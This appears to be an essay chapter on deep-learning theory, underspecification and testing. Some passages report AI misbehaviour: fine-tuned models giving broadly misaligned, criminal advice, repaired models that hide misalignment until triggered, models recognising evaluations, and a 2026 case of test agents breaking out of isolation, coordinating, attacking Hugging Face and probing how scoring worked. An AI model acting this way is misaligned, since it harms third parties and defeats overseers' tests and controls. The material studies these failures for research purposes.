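Underspecification is a different problem. The training data may fit several solutions equally well, and then something arbitrary decides which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so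 early data reveal only that difference. If R = βD, the share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R

Three epidemics with the same early growth can therefore end very differently:

| β | D (days) | β − 1/D | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.25 | 53% |

Fitting this model to the first weeks of data by gradient descent will give one of these answers, or another like them, depending on the starting value of D. More training will not help, because all of them fit the data perfectly and the loss is already as low as it can go.

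To see whether the same thing happens in real neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which means that they took one trained network and trained it further. These copies differed in their seeds and in how the researchers drew the new starting weights. They then gave all the networks stress tests, which are tests designed to check for a particular weakness. Some used distorted versions of the ordinary test images, and one, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in this table is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points:

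| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would do better on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell by much more than the copies differed from each other. A copy with a lucky seed might classify 22% of pixelated images correctly and one with an unlucky seed 17%, and both scores are poor. Distribution shift caused most of the errors on these images, and underspecification added to them.

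In language, the seed can matter much more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The worst copies had apparently learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

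All 100 copies started from the same trained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of one small added layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and others, who found that copies using the shortcut and copies using grammar lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape. So longer training would probably not have moved a network from one valley to the other.

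D'Amour and colleagues repeated this experiment with five BERTs they had trained from scratch, fine-tuning each one 20 times. The rank correlation between ordinary scores and stress test scores was only 0.07, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would have been little better than choosing at random. They also tested how far the networks relied on stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Ordinary accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5% for all 100 networks, but the correlation between a network's preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some networks therefore learned stronger stereotypes than they needed to be accurate.

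The medical results are weaker but closer to real use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on photographs from the types of camera in their training data, but on photographs from a new type of camera, their performance differed more than chance would easily explain. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions also seemed to differ in how well they performed on each skin type, but for most skin types the differences could have been due to chance.

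Some differences between seeds do not carry over to new test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all the apparent difference was due to which images happened to be in the test. This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim on the easiest standard. A sound setup, trained for long enough, reliably gives a network about as good as the last one on images of the same kind. Jordan found that the result did not hold when the training and test distributions differed.

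The same pattern appears in more recent work on speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model with six random seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On new audiobook recordings, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on these recordings. For Black American speakers, whom the model served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points.

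Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the random seed but didn't remove it. Going through the original data three times instead of once increased the seed's effect and left the error rate on audiobooks unchanged. In this case, "enough training" had to mean training on different data.

Here a random seed determined some of the details that the folk view attributes to training. Builders who know this can still work without looking inside their networks. They can train several copies, stress-test them all and keep the best. That works for weaknesses somebody has thought to test for, but the results apply only to the copy they tested, so they have to test again if they retrain the network with a new seed.

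### Narrow training, broad changes

A network can also learn exactly what its trainers are teaching and still change in other ways they didn't ask for. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

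*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. In the most informative control, the requests explained that the same insecure code was for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone had therefore not caused the misalignment, which apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever was supplying it.

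Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong advice on each subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice made the model slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did, which is worrying because people checking a dataset are more likely to miss it.

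The effect does not appear consistently across models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. In three others, it appeared with one random seed but not the other. It also tended to appear late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two large models, had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 training steps, before any broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

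Measurements of the effect are also sensitive to how they are made. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment for identical answers changes substantially with the choice of judge (usually another language model) and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length, and the quick cure disappeared when the researchers removed that difference.

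### Why the change spreads

The leading explanation is that language models learn to represent different kinds of character, including villains, from the text they first train on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the representation of a character who would give them, and because the model uses that representation on every subject, its behaviour changes on all of them. A rival explanation is that some weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

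Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such characters, comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they labelled "toxic persona". Adding this feature's pattern to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the bad answers.

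Nadaf tested the idea on a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he identified a small set of directions inside the model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning and help cause the misalignment. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method is not yet a usable fix.

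Other results fit the account only partly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal values before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites another proposal, by Soligo and others, that models become broadly bad because the optimiser can find this more easily than being bad at only one thing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the question as open.

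### Repairs that only look complete

People have found several ways to repair these models without settling why the change spreads. Wang and colleagues report that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. By ordinary tests, the repaired model would count as a working system.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked repairs of this kind more closely. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave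 when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

The original control has the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code "for a security course" had seemed fine, but one of them, GPT-4.1, was significantly misaligned when prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Early stopping may also have this weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their two early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained one.

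It is hard to say how much understanding the model's internals has helped here. Wang and colleagues sometimes detected the toxic persona feature before their ordinary tests showed any misalignment, which is evidence against the claim that such understanding is dispensable. But early stopping requires no knowledge of features, and Dubiński and colleagues exposed the hidden misalignment with better prompts, much as Pomerleau exposed the reliance on grass. To write those prompts, though, they first needed a good idea of what the model might depend on.

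### The case for relying on tests

The best argument for using systems that nobody understands comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies people's moods is still uncertain.
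2. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a plausible explanation may well be wrong.
3. A careful trial can show that a treatment works whether or not anyone can explain it.
4. So for a medical AI system, proven accuracy at a particular task can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its answers.

Good evidence supports the second step. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks. Irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death and the drugs reduced them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. A trial then followed about 1,500 patients, half of them on a placebo. After ten months, 63 people taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Doctors who trusted the mechanism had been giving patients drugs that killed some of them, and they learned this only from the trial. The test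 also had to measure deaths, since the drugs had passed an earlier one that counted irregular heartbeats.

Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Scientific American, similarly argues that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. But we have a lot of experience with how human abilities carry over to new situations. For example, a person who learned to drive on roads with grassy edges can also drive across a bridge.

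The medical comparison works best for a system with one narrow job, such as reading a certain kind of scan, which is the kind of system London has in mind. It fits a chatbot less well, because people can type anything into a chatbot, whereas regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. A company can also update its model and sell the new version under the old name, which a drug company could not do without more evidence.

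Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more general defence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot explain the process. They were writing about computer simulations, and they list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match the world.
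- Robustness analysis, which checks that the results survive small changes in the assumptions.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- The judgement of experts.

This list is sensible and requires much more than a good test score, but some of it is hard to apply to trained networks. The makers of a simulation can check it against equations they chose, whereas the makers of a network that recognises dogs have only examples. The copies of BERT would have failed a robustness analysis that changed only the seed. A history of success is also hard to carry over, because one network's good record is weak evidence about the next network from the same setup.

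Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigour means using testing, monitoring and sound design to ensure that systems perform reliably. In aeronautics, operational rigour ensures that machines behave according to well-understood theory. Nguyen writes that in AI it takes the place of that understanding. Developers test models on benchmarks, train them further on examples of good behaviour and connect them to reliable tools such as calculators.

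This seems to describe the industry accurately, and it explains how people have built so much with so little theory. Nguyen does not claim that the substitute is good enough. A benchmark score means little if the model has trained on the questions or learned a shortcut, and people often cannot rule out either. He also writes that methods for controlling models have not kept pace with what the models can do. A mathematical proof that a system will behave properly would be better, but such proofs are still hard to produce for large networks.

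### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A system that completes 10,000 trials with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 0.03%, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That rate would be excellent for a photo album but could be disastrous for a system that sets drug doses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

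The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester asks 100 questions and collects 100 answers to each, the 10,000 answers may provide little more information than 100 would, and the limit could be as high as 3%. For this reason, Nadaf counts each prompt once in his statistics, however many answers he collects.

It also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, and the system fails on a tenth of them. The system would then fail a million times in a billion uses, over three times the supposed limit, despite its perfect test score.

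In a real example, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions, with 100 answers to each. Those 800 answers alone would suggest a misalignment rate below about 0.4%. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Collecting more answers to the same eight questions would only have made people more confident in the wrong rate.

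Testers can respond by covering more kinds of request and watching for failures after release. This helps a great deal when failures are visible and mild. But as Nguyen notes, there is no reliable general way to tell whether a new input is outside the distribution a network learned from, so people who rely on the 0.03% figure often cannot know when it no longer applies.

### When a system can recognise a test

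The calculation gets worse if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the standard laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This came to light after researchers measured the exhaust of cars being driven on the road, and more laboratory tests would not have revealed it.

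Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to do something similar through training alone, because tests often look different from ordinary requests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

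A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way during it. Evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from experiments like those with the Jacobian lens, where Claude sometimes behaved worse after researchers removed its internal representations of words such as "fake". The fishing-trip model, by contrast, responded to a reminder of its training data, and there is no sign that it recognised the ordinary questions as a test.

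This is probably the most serious difficulty for the deployment claim. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a molecule cannot respond to being in a trial. More realistic tests would help, as they did with the cars, but the better a model becomes at detecting small differences between tests and real use, the more realistic the tests have to be. Looking inside the model is a separate check that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, although the tools for this are still limited.

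### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

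Much of this was a failure of containment. The attack could not have happened if the agents had been unable to reach one another or the outside world, and engineers can block a network connection without knowing anything about a model's weights. But safety depended entirely on containment because nobody could predict what the agents would do. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The case also weakens the idea that people can safely test a system before deciding whether to trust it, because here the test itself caused the harm.

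In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The testing worked, since the company found the problem before the public had the model. The case bears more directly on missing understanding than the break-in does, because OpenAI intended the model to stay within its limits and training had not reliably produced that behaviour. It does not show that OpenAI would have succeeded if it had understood the model's internals, and better training or tighter controls might still be enough.

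## Whether the missing understanding is a scientific gap

Researchers disagree about whether the missing understanding is a scientific gap. Some say that existing theory already explains what looks mysterious about neural networks, and others say that there is no explanation to find. Either way, a company that shelves a model because training did not produce the behaviour it wanted has a practical problem.

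The missing understanding is a scientific gap if four conditions hold:

1. There is a stable phenomenon, meaning something that happens reliably enough to need explaining.
2. Nobody has an adequate explanation of it.
3. People could find one.
4. There is a reason to want it.

Superconductivity met all four conditions between 1911 and 1957. Some metals reliably lost all electrical resistance when they were cold enough, no theory explained why, and wires without resistance would be useful. An explanation was also possible, though physicists could not be sure of that until three of them found it. By contrast, not knowing why a particular coin landed heads in 1911 is not a gap in physics, because nobody can find out or needs to know.

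We could be missing a theory of how training works in general, an account of what a particular network has learned, or both. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that philosophers already have separate names for these two kinds of ignorance. The four conditions may hold for only one of them.

### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, described what is still the best-known evidence of a gap in the theory of training. They took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, each in one of ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. One frog might now be labelled "truck" and the next "ship", so there was nothing to learn except the list of labels. They then trained ordinary networks on these photographs without adjusting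 any settings.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

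Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had learned nothing that applied to new photographs. Yet they had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network got 95.20% of about a million random labels right. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

The surprise was how easily ordinary training finds suitable weights, since their existence is easy to prove. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d numbers each. The network uses d weights to take a weighted sum of each image's pixel values, which gives every image a position on a line. Each image also has its own ReLU neuron, which switches on just before that image's position. Working from left to right, one can set each neuron's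 output weight so that the network's output is correct for its image. Neurons further right are still off at that position, so they don't affect the output. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

### Why the result embarrassed the theory of the day

Theorists had mostly explained good performance on new examples by limits on what a network could fit. One standard measure of this is Rademacher complexity. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is

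R = average over random labels σ of the largest possible (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n

where h can be any function that the network is able to compute. If the network can match random labels only by luck, R is close to 0. If it can match every set of labels, R is 1. A standard theorem states that, with plenty of data, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus about R. For a network that can memorise anything, this guarantees an error of no more than 100%, which is true of every network.

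The small Inception network did 14.25 percentage points worse on test images than on training images when it was trained on true labels, and 90.22 points worse when it was trained on random ones. The architecture, optimiser and settings were identical in both cases, so explanations that depend only on these cannot account for the difference.

People had also credited regularisation, meaning extra measures against overfitting, such as weight decay. But switching off both of the measures used with the small Inception network lowered its test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Regularisation did matter for AlexNet, which could not fit the random labels with weight decay switched on.

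Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the older theory, which is a set of theorems that guarantee good results only when the class of functions is limited. A sharper theorem of the same kind would not always help. If 10% of all labels, old and new, are wrong at random, a network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero, but it will disagree with at least 10% of new labels however much data it had. A theory that relies on showing that training error and error on new data are nearly equal cannot cover this case.

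The phenomenon is clearly stable, since it appeared in several architectures and two datasets, and others have found similar behaviour in methods without neural networks. For large language models, the most striking stable phenomenon is probably the scaling law.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His argument goes roughly like this:

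1. A learner can be flexible enough to fit anything and still prefer simple solutions when they fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.
2. Much simpler methods behave in the same way. A polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ will fit points on a straight line with a straight line, if there is a penalty that grows with the power, but it can also bend enough to fit pure noise.
3. Theorems that are decades old cover such learners, because they consider the particular function that training found and not everything it could have found.
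4. So these phenomena are neither unique to neural networks nor especially mysterious.

One of these theorems is short enough to use by hand. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Before seeing the data, researchers must assign each possible trained network a weight P, with the weights summing to at most 1. They can base these weights on compressed file size. If a network compresses to C bits, ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, so a smaller compressed file gives a better guarantee.

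Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 training images and compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 5%, the formula guarantees an error of at most 23.6% on new images. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be that small, because each random choice among ten labels takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits to record, and the whole list takes about 166,000 bits. At that size the formula gives 107%, which correctly guarantees nothing. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the formula gives different bounds in the two cases.

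The guarantee requires extreme compression. The small Inception network takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so it would have to shrink by a factor of 6,600 to fit in a kilobyte. But guarantees of this general kind can be surprisingly good in practice. Wilson cites one by Lotfi and others, which shows with at least 95% probability that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

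Wilson is right that nobody needs a new kind of theorem to see how a network can memorise noise and still do well on real data. People train a network, measure its training error and compress it, then use an existing theorem to work out a guarantee on its performance. This shows that a compressible network will do well, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces one.

He suggests, as a partial answer, that simple solutions take up a greater share of the weight settings that fit the data in a larger network, so almost any search will find one. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. But he says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible solutions, and that he is not claiming deep learning is fully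 understood.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations based on simplicity more generally. Which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model with good performance. Wilson's formula is not such a theorem, because its guarantee comes from counting. Only a few functions can have short files, so one of them is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. A code that gave its shortest files to bizarre functions would come with the same guarantee. Explaining success on photographs therefore requires a further assumption, that the functions that sort real photographs have short files. This assumption is probably true, but it is a large part of what needed explaining.

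### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that people can find the rest of the explanation. They want a theory that predicts averages, such as the loss, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They call it learning mechanics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since people can record every weight and every gradient, and they conclude that the obstacle is complexity. They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging:

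1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Calculations often become easier when a network is infinitely wide, and the results still tell people something about real ones.
3. A few measurements follow simple laws, including scaling laws and the sharpness limit at the edge of stability.
4. Researchers can work out how some settings should change with the size of a network, as μP does for the learning rate.
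5. Different networks often end up alike. For example, as language models get better, the way they represent things becomes more similar to the way vision models do, though the amount of similarity depends on how people measure it.

Of these, the laws are the weakest evidence that an explanation exists, because they are part of what needs explaining. Simon and colleagues reply that many laws of physics started as patterns in measurements and were explained later. But some patterns don't last. Eighteenth-century astronomers had a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It fitted the known planets and then Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but it failed badly for Neptune, and most astronomers now think it was largely a coincidence.

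### A network that can be solved exactly

Networks whose learning can be solved exactly are better evidence. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activation function. Such a network can only compute a linear function of its input, but it learns nonlinearly because its weights multiply one another.

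The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. Suppose the right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the connection between input and output, and the average of x² is 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)². If the steps are tiny, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Their product u = ab then changes at the rate

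du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s/(1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Learning starts slowly because u is small, then speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s. The table compares a strong connection with a weak one, both starting from u₀ = 0.001.

| Time | Strong (s = 4) | Weak (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
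| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

Because of the extra layer, the network has hardly started on the weak connection by the time it has learned the strong one. A network with one weight instead of two would follow du/dt = s − u and get halfway to either value at time 0.69.

Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits the relation between a larger network's many inputs and outputs into separate directions, each with its own strength. If the network is learning facts about living things, the strongest direction might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions in which the network learns these directions one after another, strongest first. According to a review chapter, *Neural networks* (2023), psychologists have long used deep nonlinear networks to model how infants learn what things are.

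This bears on the question that Wilson left open. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a linear formula has a million coefficients. A network that has learned only the ten strongest directions can be described with 20,010 numbers, so it is very compressible. In this case, the preference for a compressible solution arises because the weights start small and the layers multiply. This source differs from the one Wilson emphasises, since a random search would not find the strongest directions first. Both may contribute in real networks.

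The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, very small steps, and starting weights already lined up with the directions. According to Simon and colleagues, ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. Researchers have solved a few nonlinear networks, but each solution covers only a special case, and nobody has found a general method.

Simon and colleagues also answer several kinds of sceptic. Some say that people have tried for decades and would have found a theory by now. The reply is that the most interesting networks are recent, that many more people now work on them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is fair, but the same reply could be given after another thirty years without a theory. Others say that large language models are far too complicated. Simon and colleagues expect explaining them to take a long time, but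 say that a theory of one part, such as the learning rate, can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole.

### There may be no short explanation

If much of what happens in trained networks is computationally irreducible, as Wolfram argues, there may never be a general mathematical science of machine learning. A calculation is irreducible if it has no shortcut that avoids most of the work. Adding up the first million whole numbers has a shortcut, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total. But some simple calculations seem to have none. One starts with a row of white cells with a single black cell in the middle, and produces each new row from the previous one by a fixed rule. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these was true in the previous row: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The middle column looks random,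 and nobody knows a way to find its millionth colour without doing most of the work of producing the earlier rows.

Wolfram supports his view with very simple learning systems. In one, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules, and the aim is to make a pattern last exactly 50 steps. He changed the rule in one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept the changes that did not make things worse. Different runs found different arrangements that worked, and most were too complicated to follow. A person can solve the same problem by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but the search normally misses that solution. He concludes that training finds something complicated that happens to work, rather than building mechanisms that people would recognise.

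He is certainly right about some trained networks. The small Inception network was trained on random labels, so an explanation of how it labels its 50,000 training images has to contain all 166,000 bits of the list of labels in some form. But the network that adds modulo 113 has a short explanation, even though nobody designed it to have one. Random changes may also be a poor guide to gradient descent, especially when weight decay keeps the weights small. Nguyen is more cautious, and writes that there may be no succinct description that a person could understand.

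Irreducibility is a much weaker objection to a theory of training's overall behavior than to one that follows individual weights. The path of a single gas molecule is too complicated to predict, but doubling the pressure of the gas at constant temperature still halves its volume. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory following individual weights seems "all but hopeless" for large networks, and they do not propose one. Wolfram could count deep linear networks among the pockets of regularity he expects. He and Simon's group therefore disagree mainly about how large those pockets are, and his experiments with small grids can't settle that.

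### Whether a theory of data is what is missing

Another objection is that researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. The random-label experiment supports this, since changing only the labels turned a network that learned something into one that learned nothing useful. The "no free lunch" theorem also shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. Networks must therefore succeed because real photographs and text have some structure that suits them.

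Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are needed, and the solved example supports them. The equation cannot predict what a network will learn without the connection strengths, which come from the data. But the strengths alone are not enough, because a one-layer network learns strong and weak connections at the same speed and a two-layer network does not.

The theory of data may well be the harder half. Researchers know some regularities, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages, but nobody can describe photographs or English text fully enough to calculate what a network will learn from them. To illustrate the difficulty, Simon and colleagues challenge doubters to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values.

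### Reasons to want an explanation

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argued in 2019 that people build up "intellectual debt" when they rely on things that work before anyone knows why. Relying on one unexplained thing may do little harm, and someone may explain it later, as happened with aspirin. He worries more about relying on many. Ten unexplained drugs form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and 100 form 4,950, so testing soon falls behind.

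Machine-learning systems can also interact, because the output of one may become the input of another. Zittrain illustrates the danger with two Amazon sellers whose programs priced the same book about flies in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost $23,698,655.93. Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted the rise by multiplying the two factors, but prediction would have been much harder if two trained networks had set the prices.

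This is a good reason to want to know what particular systems have learned, but the word "debt" assumes that people can gain the missing understanding later. If a network has no short explanation, people can only limit what depends on that network.

So far, the practical gains have come mostly from the theory of training. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws, rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones, methods for tracing a network's behaviour back to its training data, and new optimisers. These save a lot of computation, but not all of them clearly come from theory. Scaling laws are fitted to experiments, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the optimisers Adam and Muon work better than simpler ones for language models. They also admit that theory plays little part in the daily work of training networks. The reasons to want an explanation of training are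 therefore partly practical and partly scientific curiosity. Simon and colleagues also want an explanation to help make AI safer, but this is still mostly a hope.

Someone who accepts all this might still object that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems. The second reply is a forecast and may be wrong. The third is stronger, because a theory that only an AI could understand would not help people check that AI. The objection is also about who should do the work, and there is a gap even if an AI is the one to close it.

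### How one gap can close without the other

Nanda and colleagues explained most of how their modular-addition network works, but they still had no general way to predict grokking, so a gap remained in the theory of training.

A complete description of how a network trains can leave open what the network has learned. The equation for a deep linear network describes training in full, but it is the same whether the strongest direction separates animals from plants or good borrowers from bad ones. Someone who wants to know which has to look at the data or the network.

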